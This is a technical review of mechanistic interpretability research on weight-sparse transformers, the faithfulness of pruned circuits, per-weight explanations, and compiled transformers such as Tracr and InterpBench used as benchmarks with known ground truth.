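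Circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models (ordinary models with few zero weights) that predicted text about equally well. Both kinds of model went through the same search, so the search's bias towards small circuits can't explain the whole difference. But the main measure of size is the number of edges (nonzero weights), which favours sparse models by definition. Between ten channels and ten neurons, a dense model has 100 edges and a sparse one perhaps only a handful. Some of the reduction would therefore appear even if the sparse model used as many nodes as the dense one. Fewer edges make a circuit easier to trace, but they don't show that the model uses a simpler algorithm.

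OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), written for a general audience, describes the quote circuit as both sufficient and necessary, so the circuit passes both halves of the ablation test. The search optimises for sufficiency (the circuit can do the task alone), so every circuit it returns will pass that half. Necessity (the rest of the model fails without the circuit) is better evidence, because the search doesn't optimise for it. But it shows only that the model needs those nodes, and the model could need them for a different computation from the one they carry out when everything else is frozen.

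### What sparsity costs

Sparser weights make text prediction worse, but widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves prediction and makes circuits smaller. Even so, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Part of the reason is that the fastest parts of a modern chip multiply whole blocks of numbers at once, and most of that work is wasted when a block is nearly all zeros. In November 2026 Barez and colleagues still described it as challenging to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

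The team doesn't expect anyone to build a frontier model this way. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that he accepts the downside of having to train new models because it makes the circuits so clean. He and his colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's representation of which type of quote mark had opened a string, and used a bridge to apply that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with the other type. They call these results preliminary.

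### How one model closes a quote

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. It works in two steps:

1. A feed-forward step early in the network reads the opening quote. One neuron responds to either kind of quote, and so marks where the quote is. Another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
2. A later attention step, at the point where the string should end, looks back for a token that the first neuron has marked. It copies the second neuron's value from there, and the sign of that value determines which closing quote the model predicts.

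Attention takes a weighted average of values from earlier tokens. The weight on token *j* is proportional to exp(*q* × *k*(*j*)), where *q* (the query) comes from the current token and *k*(*j*) (the key) from the earlier one. Suppose, for illustration, that *q* × *k* is 6 at the opening quote and 0 at nine other tokens. The quote then receives e⁶ / (e⁶ + 9), or about 98% of the attention. If the value there is +1 for a double quote and −1 for a single one, the attention step outputs about +0.98 or −0.98, and the text inside the string hardly affects the result.

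This description is about as clear as descriptions of language models get. Gao and colleagues also tested part of it outside the task. The query seems to be constant in the circuit, and replacing it with a constant across all the training text raised the loss by less than a fifth as much as removing it.

The description covers only this task, though. The circuit uses 9 of the 41 edges that connect its two central neurons and two central attention channels to the rest of the model. Only some of the circuit's nodes responded to a single concept throughout the training data.

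### A prediction about long lists

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested inside another. The circuit for this task led to a prediction about inputs not used in the search.

The model first marks each opening bracket. An attention step then gives nearly equal weight to every token, so it computes the average of these marks over the text so far:

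depth signal ≈ (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens)

A later attention step compares the signal with a threshold. If the signal is high enough, the model closes two brackets.

An average is a poor way to count brackets, because it shrinks as the text gets longer. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with 1 in 10 has an average of 0.1, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, the average falls to 0.05, and the model would probably close one bracket instead of two. Extra opening brackets earlier in the text would probably cause the opposite mistake, making the model close two brackets on a flat list.

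Gao and colleagues tested both predictions on the full, unpruned model. The model failed on long nested lists, and its failures closely followed the strength of the depth signal. A code comment with unmatched opening brackets also led the model to close a flat list with two brackets. These results are much better evidence that the circuit is true than its small size is, because the circuit was found without using these inputs or trying to predict mistakes. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* that AI researchers rarely make such predictions, though successful ones are a main reason to trust a scientific theory.

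The failure on long lists may have been likely anyway, because dense models of similar ability also failed on them. Those models may use the same averaging method, or long lists may be hard for small models in general. In the second case, a wrong circuit could have led to the same prediction. The comment attack and the close match with the depth signal are more specific results, and they are harder to explain without the circuit.

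The team also edited the bracket circuit by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate. They warn that this step can hide complexity if used carelessly. They picked three tasks whose circuits looked simple and spent about a day interpreting each circuit by hand. The third circuit, which tracks a variable's type, was only partly understandable. A few successes of this kind show that the search can find a real mechanism, but not how often it does.

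### The replication

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the main experiment as part of Anthropic's fellowship programme. Drori used four two-layer models trained on short, simple stories. One was dense, and the other three were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero.

Drori mostly reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits. On two pronoun-choice tasks, all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence should end in a question mark, only two of the three did, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes rather than edges, so the advantage doesn't come only from sparse models having fewer edges between the same nodes. The comparison is a little rough because the models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights.

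Drori then tested whether the circuits were faithful. In the ordinary pronoun task, the model reads a phrase such as "when leo ran to the beach," and should continue with "he". In a nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of only about 30 nodes that got this right more than 95% of the time. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

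A search for a 30-node circuit in a model with 10,000 nodes can choose from more than 10⁸⁷ subsets. Some of them may produce a given behaviour by accident once everything else is off, and the search is good at finding them. Earlier work found that similar searches could get good performance on vision tasks even from networks with random weights.

The nonsense task could serve as a control, as Hewitt and Liang's random labels do for probes. It is reassuring that the real task's circuit is smaller than the nonsense task's, but 10 nodes is not many fewer than 30. Running the nonsense task on dense models too would show whether sparse training makes every circuit smaller, including those the model doesn't use. If nonsense circuits shrank as much as real ones, the smaller real circuits would be weak evidence that the model had become easier to understand.

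Pruning also changed what parts of the model did. In the original model, one attention step attended from the end of the phrase back to the name. The pruned circuit had no nodes for directing this attention, so it attended equally to every token. It still worked because the only values left to average responded strongly to names and barely to anything else. The circuit therefore doesn't show how the original model picks out the name. Pruning also affected a node that detected questions in the pruned model. In the original, its activation at the end of a sentence did not predict whether the sentence was a question.

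### Circuits that learned a different rule

The most direct evidence of unfaithful circuits came from a task with two names. The model reads a phrase such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" and should choose "him", to match the first name. Drori pruned using only prompts in which the two names had different genders. Two rules give the right answer on all of those, but they disagree when the genders match:

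| Prompt | Right answer | Match the first name | Choose the opposite of the second name |
|---|---|---|---|
| "when leo went to the shop, mia urged" | him | him | him |
| "when leo went to the shop, peter urged" | him | him | her |

The original model was right 89% of the time when the genders differed and 81% when they matched, so it can't have relied mainly on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times from different random starting points and kept the 77 circuits that reached the target loss. Many of these circuits gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the genders matched. They were small and accurate on the pruning prompts, but they followed a rule that the full model did not.

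The same search with the same settings therefore produced circuits that behaved in opposite ways on new inputs. A researcher who ran it once could easily have written a careful explanation of the wrong rule. The bracket circuit passed a test on inputs from outside the search, while many of these circuits failed one. Circuit size would not have distinguished the two cases.

### How normalisation helps small circuits

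Part of the problem comes from layer normalisation, or layer norm, which divides an activation vector by a measure of its overall size. The last one comes just before the output. In simplified form, the score of the correct token depends on

*s* = *c* / *r*

where *c* is how much the nodes have written in the direction of that token and *r* is the size of the whole vector.

Suppose 20 nodes in the original model each write 0.1 towards the right answer, so *c* is 2. The vector also carries a lot of other information, and its size *r* is 10, so *s* is 0.2. If the model is pruned to two of those nodes, *c* falls to 0.2, but *r* might fall to 0.5 because almost everything else is gone. *s* is then 0.4, twice what it was. The two nodes appear to do the whole task, though they contributed only a tenth of the signal in the original model.

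To close this loophole, Drori recorded *r* in the original model and used the same values in the pruned one. The two nodes in the example would then score only 0.02. As expected, the search needed much larger circuits to reach a given loss. In the model that the 77 circuits came from, freezing *r* also made the circuits generalise better to names of the same gender. In a smaller model it made them generalise worse, which Drori found surprising. The difference may come from the search settings, since a single tuning run set these for each model. Freezing the normalisation removes one source of error but doesn't make a circuit faithful.

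Gao and colleagues may have left a similar loophole. After pruning, they fitted a scale and an offset to the final scores because the pruned models were often badly calibrated. This step, too, can amplify a weak signal, and they say they are unsure whether it is justified in general.

### Zeros, averages and adversaries

The replication is limited evidence against OpenAI's results because it deleted nodes differently. Gao and colleagues froze deleted nodes at their average activation, whereas Drori set them to zero, having found that this usually gave smaller circuits. In hindsight, Drori thought averages might have been more faithful, though they would have required about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun. All the tests of faithfulness used zeros, so they don't show how often OpenAI's own circuits have the same faults. A commenter who had run similar experiments reported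 generally finding smaller circuits with averages, so the effect on circuit size seems to vary between set-ups.

The choice of ablation also matters outside sparse models. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* identifies six ways ablation experiments commonly differ, and argues that the kind of ablation partly determines which task a circuit is for. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made activations sparse instead of weights. They found circuits with a median of 12 neurons by zeroing all neurons outside the circuit, so their circuits may need the same scrutiny.

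Gao and colleagues had acknowledged that freezing nodes at their average is not a perfect test. A stricter standard, causal scrubbing, requires that a node outside the circuit can take any value it normally takes without affecting the task. They found this much harder to satisfy with their early circuits. They defended averages on the grounds that pushing activations to unusual values should hurt performance far more often than it helps. That argument is reasonable for a deletion chosen at random, but a search that tries a huge number of deletions can find the rare ones that help, as it did in the nonsense task.

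Another commenter on Drori's post described how this can happen. Suppose two nodes outside the circuit push the answer by +3 and −3. Deleting both changes nothing, so the search can discard them as irrelevant, even though deleting only one would shift the answer by 3. Ordinary pruning tests only the combination in which every discarded node is deleted at once. With 1,000 discarded nodes, that is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations.

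The commenter proposes deleting random subsets of the discarded nodes, or letting an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. In the example, deleting each node with a 50% chance would expose the problem half the time, and an adversary would find it every time. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) sets out the underlying principle that parts of a network that don't matter for an input should be removable fully, partly or in any combination without changing the output. Its method breaks a trained network's weight matrices into simple components and learns how much each one matters.

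*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds the adversary. For each component it estimates an importance *g* between 0 and 1, then multiplies the component by a number *m* with

*g* ≤ *m* ≤ 1

A component with *g* = 1 must stay unchanged, while one with *g* = 0 can take any strength from 0 to 1. The method sometimes draws *m* at random and sometimes uses gradient ascent to find the values that change the output most. Goodfire's *Interpreting LM Parameters* describes using the method on a 67-million-parameter language model. Without limits, the adversary can break even a faithful circuit by exploiting random noise, so the commenter's team restricts it to one scheme for a whole batch of inputs.

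The nonsense circuits would fail this test because the adversary can choose to delete nothing, which restores the original model, and the original model presumably doesn't continue the sentence with "is". A circuit's worst loss therefore can't be lower than the original model's loss. The same option would also catch circuits that depend on a shrunken layer norm, so the commenter thinks the layer norm wouldn't need to be frozen.

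The wrong pronoun rule might be harder to catch. If the original model has some parts that follow the right rule and others that follow the wrong one, both sets agree on every prompt where the names differ in gender. Restoring the discarded parts would then only strengthen the right answer, and the circuit could pass. Even with the adversary, a researcher would still need new inputs to expose the wrong rule, in this case prompts where the names share a gender.

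Drori blames the pruning and says the results are little evidence of whether sparse training is promising. The post proposes changing the pruning so that it finds faithful circuits, then checking whether sparse models still have smaller ones. Until someone does this, the 16-fold figure is best read as a difference in the size of the circuits that one search method can find. Other circuit methods may have the same problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studied a popular tool that replaces parts of a model with a more readable imitation. In a toy network with a known algorithm, the tool could turn a process of several steps into a sum of single steps that gave the same answers. The error was visible only because the algorithm was known, which is also why it is appealing to test circuit searches on compiled transformers.

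### Scoring individual weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim studied single weights instead of circuits. They asked whether a short rule could predict when a weight matters across text like the model's training data. They removed one weight at a time and left the rest of the model intact, so the search effects behind the nonsense circuits could not arise.

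For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing the weight changed the model's predictions most. They showed these places to a language model, usually Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 candidate rules as short Python functions. One rule for a weight in OpenAI's model was that the current token is "import" or "from".

They tested each rule by switching the weight on in some places and off in others. Let *L*₀ be the model's ordinary loss, and Δ the increase in loss when the weight is off everywhere. Then

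recovery = 1 − (*L*(on only where the rule holds) − *L*₀) / Δ

inverse = 1 − (*L*(on only where the rule fails) − *L*₀) / Δ

A good rule has a recovery near 1 and an inverse near 0. Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by 0.0001 when the weight is on only where the rule holds, recovery is 0.9. If it rises by 0.0009 when the weight is on only where the rule doesn't hold, inverse is 0.1. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse, which is 0.9 here. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75.

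A rule that is always true would score a perfect 1 and explain nothing, so the test also rejects rules that hold at more than half of all positions. This cap makes it hard to pass by luck. A rule that picks 40% of positions at random would have a recovery of about 0.4 and an inverse of about 0.6, for a score of 0.4.

Choosing the best of 100 rules inflates the score, for the same reason that choosing the best of 20 models does. To correct for this, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim scored the chosen rule again on new text. In the strictest version, they used ten further samples and counted a weight only if its average score was high enough and clearly above the noise:

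| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | On one new sample | On ten new samples, strict test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (OpenAI's) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (from the replication) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (from the replication) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse story model passed only about 1.6 times as often as the dense one on the original text, but more than six times as often on the strict test. The ratio rose because most of the dense model's apparent successes were luck. The paper's abstract reports 12–31% for sparse models, higher than the strict results of 9.6% and 15.0%.

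The comparison between the two story models is the fairest because they were trained on the same data. Individual weights tend to matter more in a sparse model, which makes their effects easier to describe, but the sparse models still scored higher among weights with effects of similar size. Changing the language model that wrote the rules moved the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points but did not change the order of the models, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single pass rate.

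These results support sparse training in a way that circuit size can't, because the score played no part in training, choosing or pruning the models, and it covers ordinary text instead of a few hand-written tasks. The score also adds detail to the circuits. One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had their own rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for numbers with two or three digits. A weight in the quote-closing circuit scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 when they could look back up to eight tokens. That fits the circuit, which has to look back to find the opening quote.

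A rule of this kind describes when a weight matters, such as at "import", but not what the model does with it there. Separate rules for many weights also don't add up to an algorithm. The rules can't express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some weights may have failed only because the right description couldn't be written as a rule. The new samples came from the same kind of text as the old ones, so nobody knows whether the rules would hold on unusual inputs, where many of the pruned circuits went wrong.

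Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim conclude that the great majority of parameters in these sparse models have an explanation, but they count the zero weights as explained. In a model with 99% of its weights at zero, their conclusion would be true even if nobody understood the rest. Among the weights that do something, 85% in OpenAI's model and 90% in the sparse story model had no rule that passed the strict test.

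They also suggest that developers could train models to raise the share of interpretable weights. Such training could raise that share by making weights respond to simple token patterns while moving more complicated computation into combinations of weights that the test never examines.

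## Compiled transformers: testing against an algorithm that is known

Pruning can return a false circuit, and when a network has learned its own algorithm, there is no known correct answer to check the circuit against. For a compiled transformer, the correct answer is known because someone wrote the algorithm first and then translated it into the network's weights.

### A programming language that a transformer can run

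*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduces RASP, a small language in which every operation corresponds to something a transformer can do. A program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their positions, and builds new sequences from them. An elementwise operation changes each entry independently of the others, as a feed-forward layer does. For example, it can replace every "x" with 1 and everything else with 0. Two other operations, *select* and *aggregate*, together move information between positions, as does an attention head, one of the attention steps that run side by side in a layer. *Select* compares every position with every other and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and *aggregate* averages a sequence over the marked positions.

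RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. A program therefore shows how many layers and heads a network needs to run it. Weiss and her co-authors trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and the best network scored above 99.5% on seven of them. However, the attention patterns fully matched the program's on only one task. On sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program requires still averaged at least 99%. These smaller networks seem to have counted how often each possible token appeared, which is enough when there are few possible tokens.

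A developer can't plant a program in a network just by training it on the program's inputs and outputs, because the network may learn a different algorithm that gets nearly every answer right.

### How Tracr writes the weights

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compiles RASP programs into transformer weights without training. It first traces the program into a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then converts each elementwise operation into a feed-forward block and each select–aggregate pair into an attention head, and arranges these in layers so that every variable is computed before a later step uses it. Finally, it gives each variable its own dimensions in the token's vector and fills in the weight matrices. The resulting models have no layer normalisation, the step that made some pruned circuits look better than they were.

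One of Tracr's examples computes the running fraction of "x", meaning the share of tokens so far that are "x". The program has three steps:

1. Set *isx* to 1 where the token is "x" and to 0 elsewhere.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average *isx* over the selected positions.

The compiled model has two attention layers and two feed-forward layers. On the input "x a c x", they do the following:

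| Layer | What it computes | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attention | Nothing | – | – | – | – |
| First feed-forward | *isx* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Second attention | Running fraction | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Second feed-forward | Nothing | – | – | – | – |

The first attention layer is idle because the program needs a feed-forward step first and the architecture always begins with attention. The last layer is there only to complete the pair.

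The averaging works because Tracr makes the attention scores extreme. By default, a selected position gets a score of 100 and an unselected one gets 0. A special token at the start of the text gets 50, so that the head has somewhere to attend when the program selects nothing. At the last "x", four positions are selected, and each receives a weight of

e¹⁰⁰ / (4e¹⁰⁰ + e⁵⁰) ≈ 1/4

The head's output is therefore (1 + 0 + 0 + 1) / 4 = 1/2.

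Each token's vector in this model has 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, one holds *isx* and one holds the running fraction. This makes it easy to mark an explanation right or wrong. A circuit-finding tool that includes the first attention layer has made a mistake, and so has a probe that claims to read *isx* before the first feed-forward layer has written it. (The probe could still succeed, because the input already shows which tokens are "x".)

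### Squeezing a compiled model into fewer dimensions

Compiled models give each variable its own dimensions, but ordinary networks often store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which is called superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make compiled models more realistic by training them to use superposition too.

They used one matrix, *W*, to map the compiled model's vector into a smaller space. Every layer read from the small space and wrote back to it through *W*, and training changed only *W*. The loss was

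*L* = *L*(output) + Σ (*h*(*i*) − *ĥ*(*i*))²

where *h*(*i*) is the output of layer *i* in the compiled model and *ĥ*(*i*) is the output of the same layer in the compressed one. The second term penalises the compressed model for departing from the original computation even if its answers are right.

With the running-fraction program, the vector could shrink from 14 dimensions to 6 with almost no loss of performance. In an 8-dimension version, training had discarded the entries for "a", "b" and "c", which the task doesn't need. The entry for "x", *isx* and the running fraction mostly had their own dimensions, though the first two overlapped because they carry nearly the same information. The team could recognise this only because they knew what every original dimension meant.

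A sorting program gave a less reassuring result. It sorts a list of numbers without repeats by counting how many numbers are smaller than each one and using that count as its position. In the list 3, 1, 2, two numbers are smaller than 3, so 3 goes to position 2, counting from 0. To count, an attention head spreads its attention equally over the smaller numbers and the start token. If *w* numbers are smaller, the start token receives 1/(1 + *w*) of the attention. For 3, that is 1/3, and the next feed-forward layer recovers the count as 1/(1/3) − 1 = 2.

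The compressed model sorted almost perfectly. To check whether it still worked the same way as the compiled model, the team compared the two models' vectors after each layer. The average cosine similarity stayed at about 0.8. They traced the difference to the variable that holds each number's target position. The compiled model stores it as a one-hot vector, so position 2 in a list of three (counting from 0) is (0, 0, 1). The compressed model seems to have stored it as the size of a single number.

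Whether this counts as the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. The compressed model probably still counts the smaller numbers and moves each number to its place, so a description at the level of the RASP program may still be right, but a description of what each dimension means would be wrong. Cosine similarity alone can't distinguish a harmless change of encoding from a new algorithm, so the team had to look at individual variables. They call the result a setback because the compiler's labels were no longer exact ground truth.

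This result is also a warning for transparency training. The computation changed even though the loss directly penalised departures from the original and most of the weights were frozen. A network trained under a constraint such as weight sparsity is much freer to change its computation.

### TracrBench

A tool may recover one program by luck, so a fair test needs many programs. RASP is awkward to write and few people know it, so Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024), in *TracrBench*, tried to have language models write the programs. In the best result, GPT-4-turbo wrote 57 of 101 test programs correctly, with 20 examples in its prompt and five attempts at each program. It wrote 96% of the same algorithms correctly in Python. Its RASP successes were mostly on easy programs, and weighting each program by its number of RASP operations lowered its RASP score to 0.29 out of 1. Current models would probably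 do much better.

A program counted as correct only if it compiled, gave the right answers on 1,000 test inputs, and passed Tracr's own validator. The compiled transformer also had to give the right answers on the same inputs. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand, bringing the collection to 121. Most programs use 3 to 10 RASP operations, but one uses 43. The largest compiled models have 2.7 million parameters.

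They recommend the collection for testing interpretability tools but not for developing them. Compiled weights are much sparser and simpler than trained weights are likely to be, so a tool tuned on them could come to rely on that simplicity.

### Training a more natural network to follow a known circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) was designed to reduce this problem. It contains 86 small transformers trained to follow circuits chosen in advance. Of these circuits, 85 came from Tracr models, and the other was a simplified version of a GPT-2 circuit, found by earlier researchers, that completes sentences by choosing the right one of two names.

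The training relies on interchange interventions. The experimenter runs a network on one input, called the base, but replaces the activations of one part with those it has on a second input, called the source. If that part really computes *isx*, the effect on the output is predictable. Take "x a c x" as the base and "a a a x" as the source:

| What runs | Output |
|---|---|
| Base, no intervention | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |
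| Source, no intervention | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| Base, with *isx* from the source | 0, 0, 0, 1/4 |
| Base, with an unused part from the source | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 |

Gupta and colleagues assigned each component of the Tracr model to a component in the same layer of a new network with more heads. They then trained the network on three losses. The first penalises wrong answers when there is no intervention. The second applies the same activation swap to the Tracr model and the new network, and penalises any difference in their outputs. An older method, interchange intervention training, already used these two losses, but it never intervenes on components with no assigned role, so they can still contribute to the computation. The third loss covers these components by swapping the activations of one and penalising the network if its answer changes. The team calls the full method strict interchange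 intervention training.

They trained the 16 networks used in the main evaluation until they passed every intervention of both kinds on validation data. The weights looked far more natural than Tracr's. For the running-fraction task, they compared the distribution of weights in one layer with that of an ordinarily trained network. The KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the Tracr model and 0.16 for the new one. This is modest evidence of realism, since two networks with similar weight distributions can compute very different things.

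### How the circuit-finding tools scored

The team ran five tools on the 16 networks. Each tool ranks the connections between components by how likely they are to belong to the circuit, and the team scored the rankings by AUROC. ACDC, which works backwards from the output and removes connections that barely affect it, did best overall. The table compares it with the others:

| Tool | Method | Chance that a random ACDC score is higher | *p*-value |
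|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing, nodes | Learns an on–off switch for each component | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| Subnetwork probing, edges | Learns a switch for each connection | 0.54 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching | Estimates each connection's effect from gradients | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients | Smooths the estimate over several gradients | 0.56 | 0.10 |

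ACDC clearly outperforms two of these tools, but its lead over the edge version of subnetwork probing is tiny, and a *p*-value of 0.03 is weak evidence when ten pairs of tools are being compared. Earlier comparisons, which used circuits that researchers had worked out by hand, found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good. But those circuits are an unreliable standard. When Gupta and colleagues tested the GPT-2 circuit, some components outside it affected the answer more than some inside it, so a tool could be marked wrong for correctly identifying an important component.

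Of the methods that did worse, the node version of subnetwork probing is the most interesting because it resembles the pruning that Gao and colleagues used on weight-sparse transformers. The comparison is slightly unfair to it, though. Gupta and colleagues scored connections and counted one as found whenever the tool kept the components at both ends, so the node version couldn't reject a false connection between two true components.

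The networks' training may also have affected the ranking. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every intervention, and the tools that most clearly underperformed rely on gradients. These tools might do better on ordinary networks.

### Checking the answer key

Even here, the planted circuit may not fully explain the network's answers. Swapping one component not assigned to the circuit at a time had almost no effect on the answers, but replacing all such components at once with their averages did more damage. On classification tasks, the networks kept between 63% and 100% of their accuracy. On the running-fraction task, where answers lie between 0 and 1, none stayed within 0.05 of the correct value, and 84% stayed within 0.25, a wide margin for that range.

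Gupta and colleagues point out that replacing many activations at once can push any network into unfamiliar states. They also found that setting single unassigned components to zero sometimes changed the answer, and they acknowledge that their circuits may not be entirely true. For 69 networks added later, they swapped a random half of the unassigned components together during training. This discourages backup behaviour, in which one unassigned component takes over when another is disturbed. Deleting random subsets to expose false circuits in weight-sparse models relies on the same idea.

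The answer key is also coarse. It records which heads and feed-forward layers belong to the circuit, but not how they encode information, so a tool can score perfectly without showing what a component computes.

### How to test transparency training

With a known algorithm, a developer could measure whether transparency training makes a network easier to read. They would start with a network that follows a known program and make two copies. One gets transparency training. The other gets ordinary training on the same data, with the same number of steps and the same learning rate. The developer then applies several held-out tools to both copies and scores each against the program:

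gain = *S*(transparency copy) − *S*(ordinary copy)

*S* could be a tool's AUROC for finding the circuit. Suppose a tool scores 0.80 on the starting network, 0.74 on the ordinary copy and 0.82 on the transparency copy. The gain from transparency training is 0.08, the difference between the two copies. Comparing the transparency copy with the starting network would give a gain of only 0.02, because it leaves out the 0.06 drop from further training alone. Such a drop is plausible, because probes can become less accurate during training that has nothing to do with them.

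The developer would repeat this on many programs and check that both copies still do the task equally well. Circuit size should not be the score, because sparse training reduces it almost by definition.

Raw Tracr models would make poor starting points. Most of their weights are already zero, so a sparsity constraint has almost nothing to remove, and the tools may already score too well to improve much. ACDC found circuits more easily in most Tracr models than in the InterpBench ones, so networks like InterpBench's leave more room for improvement.

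The training method also has to work on a network that already exists. Gao and colleagues imposed sparsity while training from scratch, and nothing in that process would make the network follow the planted program. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes a more suitable method, which makes the attention of an already trained transformer sparse while preserving its original loss. The paper reports that fewer components then take part in specific behaviours. This is again a measure of circuit size, so the method is worth checking against a known program.

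A decompiler would be particularly useful to include because it tries to recover the program itself. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents one for small transformers like GPT-2. It rewrites the network as an equivalent program in a variant of RASP, assuming that layer normalisation can be replaced by a fixed linear step. This program is far too long to read, because its length grows exponentially with the network's depth. The decompiler therefore prunes the parts that don't affect the output and tries to replace learned matrices with simple operations, such as "attend to the same token". It accepts the simplified program if, on at least 90% of inputs, the program and the network make the same predictions at every trained position.

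Because the decompiler prunes, it could also produce a short program that the network doesn't follow. A developer could count how often that happens on networks with known programs, then see whether transparency training makes it rarer.

No published study seems to have made this comparison, though a study of such a narrow question would be easy to miss. The closest is an experiment on ordinary fine-tuning.

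### Fine-tuning a compiled counter

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, compiled a model that counts the letter "a" in a string and fine-tuned it to count "b" instead. In some of the training data, the number of "b"s always exceeded the number of "a"s by a fixed amount. If that amount is 1, a model can answer all of those examples correctly by counting "a" and adding 1. It would correctly answer 2 for "abb", but would answer 1 instead of 3 for "bbb".

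The attention patterns suggest that the models often took this shortcut. With a low learning rate, the fine-tuned model still attended to "a". A higher rate could change the pattern, but only when the training data did not contain the fixed difference. Jain and colleagues call the small addition to an old algorithm a wrapper, and they found more evidence for wrappers in networks that had learned to count through training. In some of these networks, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the old ability, and the old count could still be recovered with linear probes.

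In a test of transparency training, a low learning rate may leave the program intact in both copies because neither has changed much, so the training has had no real chance to help. But a high rate may destroy the program. A developer should run the comparison at several rates and report how often the program survived at each.

### When the training replaces the program

Once training has changed a copy, the original program may no longer be the right answer. Suppose transparency training turns the two-layer sorting program into the one-layer method of counting each possible token. A tool that correctly describes the new method would lose marks, and a tool that wrongly reports the old one would gain them. The developer has to check each copy before scoring any tools:

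| What the check finds | What to do with the copy |
|---|---|
| The same program in the same components | Score the tools as planned |
| The same program, with a variable moved or re-encoded | Correct the answer key, then score |
| A different program, or none that anyone can identify | Report it as replaced, and don't score it |

Interchange interventions can show whether a copy still follows the running-fraction program, which correct outputs can't do, as the compressed sorting model showed. If the copy does follow it, giving it *isx* from another input should change its answers exactly as the program predicts. The developer should use inputs from outside the training data and also swap the components that are supposed to be unused, because a copy might keep the old program while a second mechanism also contributes to its answers.

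When a variable has moved, the developer has to search for its new location. Sutter and colleagues found that a flexible enough search can succeed even in a random network, so the developer should allow only simple mappings, such as linear ones, and confirm each on inputs that were not used to find it.

Discarding copies that lost their program can bias the result. If 18 of 20 programs survive ordinary training but only the 12 simplest survive transparency training, tools will score better on the transparency-trained copies even if the training didn't help. The developer should compare scores only for programs that survived both kinds of training, and report the losses separately. A method that often replaces the program isn't necessarily bad, since the new algorithm might be easier to understand, but this test can't show whether it is.

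The developer could also stop the program from changing by continuing to use InterpBench's intervention losses while training both copies. More programs would then survive, but the test would measure only whether transparency training makes a fixed algorithm easier to find. Real transparency training may work mainly by changing which algorithm the network learns. The interventions would also no longer be held out, so the developer would need another check that the program had survived, such as ablations.

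### Would the results carry over to language models?

Lindner and colleagues advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar. Compiled models store each variable in its own dimensions, and a tool that relies on this may be unable to read a messier network. Failure looks more informative than success. Gupta and colleagues argue that a tool that can't find the circuit in a tiny network won't give faithful results in a large one, and Thurnherr and Scheurer similarly expect a tool that can read trained transformers to read compiled ones too.

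This presumption is sensible but has exceptions. Lindner and colleagues note that some tools might rely on features that only real models have. InterpBench's small gradients may be another exception, if they caused gradient-based tools to fail for a reason that wouldn't apply elsewhere. A developer who sees a tool fail on these networks should look for the cause before giving up on the tool.

For transparency training, what the small networks leave out matters more than their scale. Language models are hard to read largely because many tasks share the same components and many features share the same dimensions. Each InterpBench network does only one task, and Gupta and colleagues didn't test sparse autoencoders on these networks because they have too few features to separate. If transparency training works by separating overlapping features, it has little to separate here, and a gain of zero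 would be almost no evidence about its value in a language model. RASP also leaves out how language models constantly raise or lower the probabilities of several possible next words.

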